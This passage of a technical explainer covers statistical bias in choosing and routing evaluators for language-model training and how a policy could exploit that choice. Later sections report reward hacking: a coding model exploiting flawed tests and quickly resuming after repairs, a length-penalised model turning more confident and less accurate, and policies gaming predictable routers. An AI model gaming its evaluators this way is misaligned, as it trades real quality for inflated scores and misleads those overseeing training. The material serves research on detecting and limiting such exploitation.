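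Chance explains little of these differences. The ranking criterion picked the same configuration in 88% of the splits, and the acceptable-share criterion did so in 99%. More labels would therefore mostly have led to the same choices. Lyu and Thompson also tried to combine two goals by picking the best ranker among configurations whose acceptable share was within five points of the workers' share, but no configuration qualified in 72% of the splits.

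The experiment is a limited test of routing because the researchers chose one judge for all tasks, had already examined the configurations on the same data, and had only one worker's rating for each response. The reported errors come from the held-out halves alone, so they don't show how much each winner's performance fell between the two halves.

The results show a risk for routers that rank evaluators by ordering accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned Qwen model ranked almost the same share of pairs correctly, 59.5% and 59.6%, but Qwen's average score was 4.4 points higher on the nine-point scale. A router would treat them as equally reliable. If it switched from Opus to Qwen on more prompts, the average reward would rise even if the policy's responses stayed the same.

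## What happens when the same validation items are used repeatedly?

The calculations so far assume that a developer makes one choice on one set of labelled items. Labels are expensive, so developers tend to reuse the set when they add a judge to the pool, reword a judge's prompt or adjust the router. They then compare each new option with a current winner whose score is partly due to luck on the same items.

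In the earlier example of four reward models, each with a true accuracy of 75%, the luckiest got 80 out of 100 validation items right. Suppose the developer then tests a fifth model with a true accuracy of 77%. If the models' errors are independent, the fifth model would outscore the current winner about 60% of the time on 100 new items. On the old items it has to beat 80, which it does only about 20% of the time, so the developer will probably keep the worse model.

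A developer who repeatedly compares two models on the same validation set and keeps the higher scorer ends up with the same model as one who tests them all at once and picks the highest scorer. With 50 equally good models, the winner's score would be 9.7 points too high on average, even if the developer tested them one at a time over a year. A developer who considers only the latest two-model comparison would expect the score to be about 2.4 points too high. The winner's recorded score also never falls, because only a higher-scoring model can replace the current one.

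Looking up the same scores twice doesn't widen the selection gap, since the router picks the same evaluator. The gap grows when the developer adds new evaluators and scores them on the same validation items. It can grow faster if the developer designs those evaluators by studying mistakes on these items, because a fix may work on them and few others.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

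Hu and Tang measured this build-up in the instruction-rewriting systems mentioned earlier. Each run of their main study starts from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." A Qwen model receives the current instruction and four mistakes it made, then writes four new versions. The system scores these on a small selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. It repeats this for 20 generations with the same selection set.

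The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K. For each task, Hu and Tang estimated true accuracy on 600 items that they had not used for selection. Even with 600 items, the standard error of a measured improvement is 1.5 to 2 points.

Hu and Tang call the main study pre-registered, meaning that they fixed the hypotheses and the design in a dated written plan before the first run. They list their departures from the plan, including an analysis script that they finished ten minutes after the runs began. The study used eight runs for each combination of model, task and selection method. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set changed only the scoring. This table gives the results for the simple keep-if-better rule, in percentage points:

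| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Excess of final score, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess of final score, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The real gain is the improvement on the 600 held-out items, and the excess is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy. The excess was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. This drop in the excess was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance.

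On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. On TREC, the instructions did improve, and the larger selection set led to better ones. The larger set made no clear difference to the real gain on the other two tasks.

The excess grew over the run. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten, after subtracting the starting instruction's own error. With 256 items, it was still only 1.7 points in the last ten.

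Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a published system for improving prompts. With 16 validation items, the gain on TREC was 45.0 points by GEPA's validation scores, but the real gain was 18.5. With 256 items, the estimated gain was 17.0 and the real gain was 19.0. The smaller set gave a far worse estimate but about the same real gain, probably because testing each candidate on fewer items allowed more search. For the same number of scored answers, GEPA collected 91 candidate programs with 16 items and only nine with 256.

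These experiments select instructions rather than evaluators. The same bias can arise when selecting evaluators, because an evaluator's measured accuracy is also an average over a limited set of items, and the highest scorer may have been partly lucky. The size of the bias may differ, though. A run tests up to 80 rewrites, while the routers described earlier choose among four to ten evaluators. After the first generation, most rewrites also made the instruction worse, which may not be true of newly released reward models. The closest parallel is a developer who keeps rewording a judge's prompt and testing it on the same labelled items.

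### Lock-in

The error in a measured improvement is the new option's error minus the current winner's error. If the winner's score is ten points too high, an equally good rewrite with an accurate score looks ten points worse. This can cause what Hu and Tang call lock-in, where the system keeps an instruction that it chose partly by luck and rejects real improvements.

Some of the results fit the idea that the old winner's lucky score makes every challenger's improvement look smaller. With 16 items, validation scores overstated the improvement from rewrites accepted in the first generation by 9.1 points, close to the 9.0 predicted by the statistical model for fresh items. For rewrites that later replaced an already selected instruction, the overstatement was 5.2 points, while the model would predict 9.7.

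It is less clear that lock-in does any harm. In a separate set of runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on the held-out items. The share of rewrites that looked better on the selection set fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in the last ten or so, while the share that looked better on the held-out items fell only to 16%. Only 2.3% of the late rewrites gained more than 1.8 points on the held-out items, and smaller gains can't be distinguished from zero with 600 items, so most of the apparent missed improvements may be noise. Hu and Tang therefore treat lock-in as a hypothesis and don't claim to have isolated it as a cause.

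A high bar for acceptance can even help when most proposals are bad. In one small experiment on TREC, Hu and Tang drew 64 new selection items in every generation. The system accepted 33 rewrites over three runs, compared with 16 when it reused the items, and a larger share were harmful (39% against 25%). The final gain was 14.4 points with fresh items and 21.3 with reused ones. This is limited evidence, since each method had only three runs and the fresh-item runs had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. Fresh items make each comparison fair, but they don't guarantee a better final choice.

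### Stricter rules and less noise

If the best-scoring rewrite wins partly by luck, an obvious response is to require stronger evidence before it replaces the current instruction. Hu and Tang tried three rules for this. The first accepts a rewrite only if its improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level. The second, select-then-confirm, picks the best rewrite on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. The third uses earlier pilot runs to estimate how much of a measured gain is likely to be real, and accepts the rewrite only if the corrected gain is positive.

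None of these alternatives beat keep-if-better on average over whole runs. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points lower and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, though either difference could be chance. The significance test accepted three rewrites in 32 runs, while keep-if-better accepted 69. Its scores were less inflated because it accepted so few rewrites, but it also missed 7.4 points of real gain on TREC with the small model and 12.3 with the larger one.

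The rules did better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh items. Keep-if-better decisions with 16 items lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average, and the pilot-based rule did 0.77 points better. That advantage disappeared in full runs that reused the same validation items.

Reducing the noise appears more promising. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that improve by revising their own written advice, called skills. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks on which the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. When the system averaged 16 attempts at each validation task instead of using one, the mean final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the score of the best skill from any run rose from 64.8% to 72.7%.

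Zeng and colleagues inspected the runs and found what looks like lock-in. With one attempt per task, an ordinary skill occasionally scored around 80% by luck. Later skills couldn't beat that score, and the run stalled within four rounds. Averaging over multiple attempts removed most of these inflated scores.

Zeng and colleagues give no error bar for the three-point difference, so its size is uncertain. The rest of the study makes a real effect plausible, because there was a lot of noise to remove. With only one attempt to judge from, the selector picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. In 32 ordinary runs, the system's own scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, depending on the method and model. When the researchers tested the same skills again on the same tasks, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4.

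A simple calculation suggests why less noise might help where stricter rules did not. Suppose some changes are truly three points better than the current option and others are three points worse, and that errors in the measured difference are normally distributed.

| Rule | Standard deviation of the error | Accepts the better change | Accepts the worse change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any measured gain | 6 points | 69% | 31% |
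| Only gains above 6 points | 6 points | 31% | 7% |
| Any measured gain | 1.5 points | 98% | 2% |

The stricter rule blocks most bad changes, but it also blocks most good ones because it uses the same noisy scores. If all the noise came from the attempts, averaging 16 of them would cut the error to a quarter, which would make it possible to tell good changes from bad ones. Luck would also inflate the current winner's score less, so challengers would have less to overcome. This would require 16 times as many attempts.

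Averaging repeated attempts can't remove the noise that comes from which tasks happen to be in the validation set. In Hu and Tang's main study, the model's answers were nearly the same every time, so most of the noise came from the choice of items. The way to reduce it was to use a larger selection set, which raised the real gain on TREC but not clearly on GSM8K. Reward models also need more labelled items, because their scores don't normally change on a rerun. A judge that samples its verdicts benefits from averaging, but only until the choice of labelled items becomes the main source of error.

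### When the bias is small

Reuse doesn't always cause errors of ten points or more. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own program for automated model selection, which tries many prediction models on a table of data and keeps the best. The program originally scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest score. The corrected version chose its model using separate validation data, but also recorded each candidate's test score.

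This allowed Zhang and Zhao to calculate, for the same search, how much higher the best test score was than the test score of the model they would have picked using the validation data. Averaged over 58 classification datasets, the difference was 0.11 accuracy points after two candidates, 0.13 after ten and 0.27 after 80. Few searches reached 80 candidates, so the last figure partly reflects shorter searches.

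A standard formula bounds the expected excess of the highest of K scores by σ√(2 ln K), where σ is the standard error of one score. For these datasets, the bound is 1.30 points, about five times the measured bias. The gap arises mainly because every candidate was scored on the same test rows, and errors that all candidates share don't affect which one wins. Part of the gap also comes from using different baselines, since the formula compares the winner with an average candidate, while Zhang and Zhao compared it with one that was already well chosen.

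The bias also varied by dataset. It was zero on two thirds of the datasets compared, where both methods picked equally good models, and it reached 3.25 points on one. Even a small average bias can matter when competitors are close. Choosing models on the test data raised the program's share of wins against two rival systems from 32.7% to 37.5%, with the candidates and their training data unchanged.

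A developer choosing evaluators shouldn't expect a bias as small as 0.27 points, because the typical test set here had about 6,000 rows. With 100 labelled items, the standard error is nearly eight times as large, and if the bias grew in proportion, it would be about two points.

### What theory guarantees

Adaptive data analysis is the study of what happens when earlier results on a dataset influence the next question someone asks of it. The usual guarantees for held-out data assume that the developer chose the question before seeing any results. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn that a developer who reuses a held-out set can easily overfit to it. They also prove that reuse remains valid if, roughly, the answers the developer sees reveal little about the particular items in the set.

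One of their conditions limits how much information the answers contain. Suppose a developer tests 20 new evaluators in turn and learns only whether each one beat the current winner. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰ patterns, about a million. If the developer follows a fixed plan for responding to the answers, the plan can lead to at most about a million final evaluators, and the validation items have no influence on which evaluators are on that list.

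If an evaluator is fixed in advance, the chance that its accuracy on n items exceeds its true accuracy by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Multiplying this by 2²⁰ bounds the chance that any evaluator on the list has its accuracy overstated by that much. Setting the new bound to 5% means there is at least a 95% chance that the final evaluator's accuracy is overstated by no more than 2.9 points with 10,000 items. With 100 items the limit is 29 points, which is too weak to be of much use. These limits hold even if the developer is trying to overfit, so the error in ordinary use should be much smaller.

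The other condition is differential privacy, which Dwork and the same co-authors had introduced to this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). A method is differentially private if replacing any one item barely changes the probability of any answer the method might give. Such methods usually add random noise to their answers. This prevents a developer from tuning an evaluator to the quirks of individual items. Dwork and colleagues also prove that the protection still holds when a developer combines steps of both kinds and lets each result guide the next step. The noise makes every answer less exact, which is a serious drawback for someone with only a few dozen labels.

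### Routers that learn during training

LASeR and BayesianRouter update their estimates from new responses during training, so reusing validation items doesn't affect them in the same way. But earlier results determine which evaluator gets the next item, and this creates two biases in opposite directions.

In this example, two judges, A and B, are each right half the time. A router tests each judge on one item, then gives a third item to the judge that did better, or to A if they tied. The table shows each judge's final measured accuracy, averaged over the two possible results of the third test. The four rows are equally likely.

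| First results | Third item goes to | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | A | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only A right | A | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Only B right | B | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both wrong | A | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Both judges have a true accuracy of 0.50, but each one's measured accuracy averages 0.44. This happens because, as noted earlier for LASeR, further items correct an early overestimate more often than an early underestimate. A developer who always reports A's measured accuracy, or always B's, will report too low a number on average.

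A developer who reports the higher of the two judges' accuracies will report 0.69 on average, which is 0.19 too high. This is the optimizer's curse again, and here it outweighs the downward bias. The extra test of the leader reduces the overestimate. If the third item always went to A, the higher accuracy would average 0.75.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that the downward bias occurs whenever the selection method meets two conditions. First, all else being equal, a higher average for an option never makes the router less likely to pick it. Second, when the router passes over an option, that option's record does not affect the choice among the others. Several common bandit methods meet both conditions, including Thompson sampling, which BayesianRouter uses, and a method that, like LASeR, adds a bonus for uncertainty.

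In *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) distinguish three sources of bias in sample averages. Sampling promising options more often biases averages downward. Choosing the best-looking option to report biases its average upward, as does stopping the experiment when an option looks good.

Neither result applies exactly to LASeR or BayesianRouter. The theory assumes that each option's results come from a fixed distribution, but the policy and the loss it produces change during training. Both routers also share information between similar items instead of keeping a simple average for each evaluator. The mechanism should still operate, but the size of its effect in these systems is unknown.

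In simulations with three options and 500 rounds, Nie and colleagues found that the averages for all three options were too low. With an uncertainty bonus, the method kept sampling the best option, so the bias in that option's average soon shrank towards zero. Without the bonus, the method sometimes stopped sampling the best option after low early results, and that option's average stayed too low. The averages of the weaker options could remain too low with or without the bonus.

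After a long run, a bandit router may have a fairly accurate estimate for the evaluator it uses most and estimates that are too low for those it has rarely used. A developer who uses the router's log to rank evaluators and drops the lowest may discard some that ranked low only because of poor early results.

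## Can a model in training exploit the choice of evaluator?

The examples so far have mostly used a fixed policy. Training moves the policy towards whatever the evaluators score highly. When a router picks the evaluator, the policy might also learn to write responses that get routed to a favourable one. Researchers have measured the first effect in detail for single evaluators. There is a theory of the second effect and some related evidence.

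### Optimising against one evaluator

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, the stand-in for true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and optimised a policy against each one. They then used the gold reward to check whether each policy had really improved.

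The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the policy's average gold score minus the starting policy's. The distance d, which measures how far optimisation has moved the policy, is the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's responses. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.35 for best-of-16 and 2.43 for best-of-1,000. The coefficient α describes the early gain in quality, and β describes how strongly the evaluator's errors reduce quality as d grows.

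The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a policy could gain more from them before quality fell. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar gain, so the same value of d does not represent the same amount of optimisation in the two methods. Penalising drift from the starting model had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

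If the evaluator's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, as in the earlier best-of-16 model, the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in the training data, but not beyond it.

These curves show how an overrated evaluator can lead a developer to optimise too far. Suppose the best-of-n formula holds with α = 1, and the developer estimates from validation data that β is 0.2. The developer would stop at the predicted peak, d = 2.5, expecting a gain of 1.25. This takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. If the evaluator did well in validation by luck and β is really 0.3, the gain at that point is only 0.63. The maximum gain is then 0.83, which takes 43 responses per prompt to reach.

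### Newer measurements

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how the highest gold score that best-of-n reaches depends on the amount of labelled data. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the other reward models were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the growth is clearly slow.

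They also proved a limit on the possible gain in a simplified model with normally distributed quality:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part that depends on KL divergence has the same form as the earlier bound on the highest of many scores, and Aouad and colleagues trace it to research on selection bias in adaptive data analysis. Because the part that depends on M limits how much optimisation a small dataset can support, they recommend letting the KL divergence grow in line with log(pM).

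A router's pool may contain evaluators trained on very different amounts of data. Reducing the amount of training data, M, from 300,000 to 3,000 lowers the recommended KL divergence by about 4.6, so a single KL limit for the whole training run could suit one evaluator and be far too loose for another.

Performance on the gold reward can fall steeply in real training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model by reinforcement learning in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with known flaws, while a complete set served as the gold reward. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%.

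Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A policy has only five possible responses, and two evaluators score them differently:

| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Score from evaluator A | Score from evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
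| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Evaluator A is nearly right about the three common responses but greatly overrates the two rare ones. Applying best-of-n with its scores gives these averages:

| Responses sampled | Average score from A | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

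With a few samples, best-of-n mostly replaces bad responses with c, the best one. With many samples, the rare overrated response e is likely to appear and be selected. True quality peaks at about 0.68 with eight samples, then falls towards e's quality of 0.10.

Evaluator B overrates response a, which is already the most common. Best-of-2 with B's scores lowers true quality from 0.31 to 0.18, without any initial improvement. The shape of the curve therefore depends on which responses the evaluator misjudges, as well as by how much. A validation set of ordinary responses would easily reveal B's flaw, since half of them would be a. It could easily miss A's flaw, because a sample of 100 responses would not include e about 61% of the time.

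### What changes when a router picks the evaluator?

Suppose three evaluators each independently overrate 10% of responses, and the policy writes 20 responses to a prompt. The chance that at least one response can get an inflated score depends on how the system picks an evaluator.

| Condition for an inflated score | Share of responses that meet it | Chance of at least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The one evaluator fixed for the prompt overrates the response | 10% | 88% |
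| At least one of the three overrates it, and the response determines which one scores it | 27.1% | 99.8% |
| All three overrate it | 0.1% | 2% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − share)^20. When the system fixes the evaluator before the policy writes anything, the chance is 88% whichever of the three it picks. The system may pick a worse evaluator because of a lucky validation record, but the policy still has only one evaluator's errors to exploit. When the response can determine which evaluator is used, a response that fools any of the three might get through.

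The 99.8% figure is a worst case in which every response that any evaluator overrates goes to an evaluator that overrates it. A router that read each response and then picked an evaluator at random would still give 88%. A perfect router would lower the chance to 2%, because it would send a response to an evaluator that overrates it only when all three do. Letting the choice depend on the response can therefore make exploitation easier or harder.

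Training tends to push such a router towards the worse end of that range. Even if the router usually avoids bad evaluators in tests on ordinary responses, it will sometimes pick one that overrates a response, and training then makes similar responses more common. Eventually, the policy may produce mostly responses that the router handles badly.

The example assumes that the evaluators make independent errors. If all three overrated the same 10% of responses, the chance would be 88% in every row, and routing would not change the policy's opportunities. Even with independent errors, 88% is already high, so choosing by response mainly adds to an existing problem by raising the share of exploitable responses from 10% to at most 27%.

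### When an agent can influence its own reward

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of agents that learn what to maximise while already trying to maximise it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, then adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to do well in.

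If the parents always agree, asking either one merely reveals an answer that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. Formally, the probability of a reward function R after a history h of actions and observations must have the form

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where μ ranges over the possible environments. The environment determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent's actions can only provide evidence about which environment it is in.

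If a child knows that their mother would say "banker" and their father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. This learning process is riggable, which means the agent's actions can change the expected reward function. If each parent's answer is instead an independent coin flip between the two careers, the child can't favour banking on average, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the goal.

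Riggable learning can lead an agent to make choices that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 points are available after asking her, which leaves 9 after the penalty, and only one point is available after asking the father. But asking the father would have scored one point more under either reward function.

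An agent can also avoid learning. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent could have known this. But as long as it asked neither, it could count half of the banker's reward, so it went straight for the banker's prize. It recorded a value of 4.9, but its score under the correct reward function was −0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual, such as the reward someone would have written down if nobody had switched the agent on. A router could do something similar by choosing each prompt's evaluator based on the frozen starting model's responses, so that training could not change the choice. However, an evaluator suited to the starting model's responses may not suit those of the trained policy.

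Even when a policy can't influence which evaluator is chosen, it can still exploit flaws in the evaluator itself. Gao and colleagues, for example, trained every policy in their experiments against a single fixed reward model, which passes the test because there is no choice to influence. The test shows only whether routing gives the policy an additional way to raise its score.

### Which routers can a policy influence?

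The answer depends mainly on what the router reads and whether it keeps learning.

| Evidence the router uses | Example | Can the policy affect the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt, with a fixed rule | the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on labelled pairs | no, if the prompt contains none of the policy's own text |
| The responses as well | BayesianRouter and uncertainty-based routing | yes, for the current responses |
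| The policy's training loss | LASeR and BayesianRouter | yes, for later responses |

If a fixed rule chooses the evaluator from the prompt alone, and each prompt comes from a dataset, the policy can't influence the choice. In a longer conversation, however, the prompt for the fifth turn includes the policy's first four responses, so the policy could steer the conversation towards a subject with a lenient evaluator. An agent that writes its own notes or divides a task into smaller ones could influence the choice in the same way.

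If a router reads each response before choosing its evaluator, ordinary training is enough to make a model exploit that choice. Each response's score depends on the evaluator the router picked, so training reinforces responses that get a favourable evaluator. The model doesn't need to plan ahead or know that the router exists.

How much a model in training can gain from the choice of evaluator depends on which responses share an evaluator. If a router picks a judge separately for each response, a response could gain several points by going to a judge that gives higher scores, such as the Qwen model in Lyu and Thompson's experiment. BayesianRouter sends both responses in a pair to the same reward model, so a general tendency to score high cancels out. The model in training could still benefit if its pairs tended to go to a reward model that scores the wrong response higher.

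Uncertainty-based routing sends unfamiliar pairs to the stronger judge. This should help with the failure that Gao and colleagues consider most important, since a policy that drifts away from the reward model's training data will face the judge more often. But a policy can still exploit the reward model's errors on familiar pairs without triggering the check, much like the agent that avoids asking its parents. Xu and colleagues don't report whether this happened in their training runs.

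Routers that learn from the policy's loss are riggable in the formal sense, because a policy with different preferences would produce different losses and lead the router to choose other evaluators. But this effect comes in later batches, and ordinary training rewards responses for their current scores, not for making a favourable evaluator more likely next time. Armstrong and colleagues' agent, by contrast, considers those later effects when choosing its actions.

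A loss-based router can still drift without any such planning. Suppose it picks OLMo for several batches, and the policy learns OLMo's preferences. Similar OLMo verdicts then become easier for the policy to fit, which lowers the loss and makes the router more likely to pick OLMo again. This could entrench an evaluator that was ahead only by luck. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader process of this kind, in which policies and evaluators adapt to each other and may end up with the same blind spots.

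Two details of LASeR affect how strong this loop could be. The DPO loss compares the policy with its version from the previous training iteration. The two are identical when each iteration starts, so the loss is log 2 (about 0.69) whichever evaluator the router picks. This limits how long an advantage from the DPO loss can build up. In the reasoning experiments, though, the second loss term depends directly on the probability the policy assigns to the preferred response, so the advantage can carry over between iterations.

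LASeR also represents each prompt using the policy's own internal features. As training changes the policy, the router can receive different features for the same prompt, so its earlier estimates may not apply as they did before. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how much this changes the choices. Wu and Lu observed that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches. This is consistent with the feedback loop, but it would also happen if one reward model had a lower loss from the start.

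### Closing one flaw can redirect optimisation to another

A router might protect training by avoiding an evaluator where it is weak, but the policy will then optimise against the replacement's flaws. Two studies from 2026 show how this can happen when developers repair a single evaluator.

Beigi and colleagues copied their coding model at step 180, when about 40% of its solutions exploited flaws in the incomplete tests. They continued training the copies under different rewards, without telling the model about the change. For some copies, they repaired two of the three known flaws in the tests. After 60 steps, the remaining flaw accounted for 85% to 91% of all exploitation in each of these runs.

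A high share is unsurprising because only the remaining flaw still earned a reward, so the total amount of exploitation is more informative. The policy exploited the remaining flaw in 49% to 61% of solutions, depending on which flaw it was. Exploitation levelled off at about 65% when all three flaws were unrepaired, so repairing two of them reduced it only modestly. These copies had already learned to exploit the tests, and an earlier repair might have had a different effect.

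Training on the gold reward worked much better, but only while it continued. Exploitation fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, then to 3%. When Beigi and colleagues brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, exploitation passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 for the original model. When questioned directly, the model had still recognised how flawed solutions could pass, even while it was producing few of them.

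When a router alternates between evaluators, a period with a better evaluator may suppress exploitation of a weaker one without removing what the policy has learned about it. Exploitation could then resume quickly if the router switches back to the weaker evaluator. Beigi and colleagues changed the reward by hand and at most twice in a run, so the effect of frequent switching is unknown.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a subtler shift when they tried to stop a reward model from favouring long answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for each token, using four training runs at each of three penalty levels. Between no penalty and the highest penalty, these measures changed:

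| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the policy became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty hadn't changed confidence or open-ended accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimisation shifted from increasing length to increasing confidence, partly because shorter answers have less hedging and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Shorter answers also leave less room to work through a problem, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

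No score calculated only on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The proof uses four cases with the same test responses, reward model and repair, but different starting policies. The four trained policies have different outcomes, but any score calculated on the test set is the same in all four cases.

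The proof covers repairs to a reward model, but the problem is similar for a router. The router's validation data might show that switching from Qwen to OLMo removes a preference for long answers, but contain no examples of the responses a policy would learn to write with OLMo as its evaluator. Detecting those responses requires testing what the policy writes after optimisation, and checking for other flaws as well as the one that prompted the switch.

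Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of such repairs, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another flaw. They also tested one published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across all responses to a set of chat prompts, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and for three of them this new correlation was stronger than the original one. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so the overall correlation was misleading, as it was for the judges discussed earlier.

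### The case for varying the evaluator

Nguyen and colleagues argue that using several evaluators could keep a policy from exploiting any one of them, and Wahi's five responses show how. Suppose that after the policy writes each response, a coin flip decides whether evaluator A or B scores it. The average scores are 0.45 for a, 0.475 for b, 0.825 for c, 0.66 for d and 0.55 for e. A policy that maximises its average score will always write c, the best response, even though each evaluator alone would lead it to one of the two worst.

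The protection disappears if the policy can predict the evaluator. Suppose a fixed router sends maths prompts to A and writing prompts to B, and the same five kinds of response are possible for both. The policy can learn to give response e to maths prompts and response a to writing prompts. Its average score rises from 0.825 to 0.95, while true quality falls from 0.90 to 0.05. The policy can exploit each evaluator separately even though the router is uninfluenceable, meaning that the policy can't change which evaluator scores a prompt.

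A router improves accuracy by sending each kind of prompt to the evaluator that seems best at it, but this makes its choices more predictable and so easier to exploit. Choosing evaluators at random is harder to exploit but gives up the gain in accuracy, and real routers fall somewhere between these two approaches.

A simple calculation shows when partial variation is enough. Suppose a flaw adds b points when one evaluator scores the response and costs c points when any other does, and the policy can't predict the choice. If the flawed evaluator scores a share w of the responses, exploiting the flaw raises the average score only when

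w × b > (1 − w) × c

With b = 2 and c = 1, exploiting the flaw raises the model's expected reward if the flawed evaluator scores more than a third of the responses. LASeR used Qwen for about half of the maths prompts, so exploiting such a flaw in Qwen would raise the expected reward on those prompts. If the other evaluators don't penalise exploitation, c is zero, and exploiting the flaw raises the expected reward as long as the flawed evaluator scores any responses. Varying the evaluator then weakens the incentive without removing it.

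Switching evaluators between prompts protects best-of-n less than it protects training. If one evaluator scores all the responses to a prompt, the system returns the response that this evaluator overrates most. Using a different evaluator for the next prompt doesn't change that result. Only training averages over evaluators, because it combines the lessons from many prompts in a single policy.

Gao and colleagues' formula suggests another benefit of change, at least when developers replace the reward model with a newly trained one. If they do this k times over a run, and each new model starts with the same coefficients, the final gold score becomes

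R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The predicted extra gain over a single reward model is βd log k. This prediction rests on assumptions that the paper didn't test, and it can hold only up to some maximum k. It also relies on new reward models trained with fresh labels for the kinds of responses the policy has learned to write. A router that reuses the same four models lacks this new information.

Random selection did well in LASeR's tests, which is consistent with the argument for variety but doesn't prove it. Better average rewards could produce the same final accuracy even if the policy exploited each reward model as much as before.

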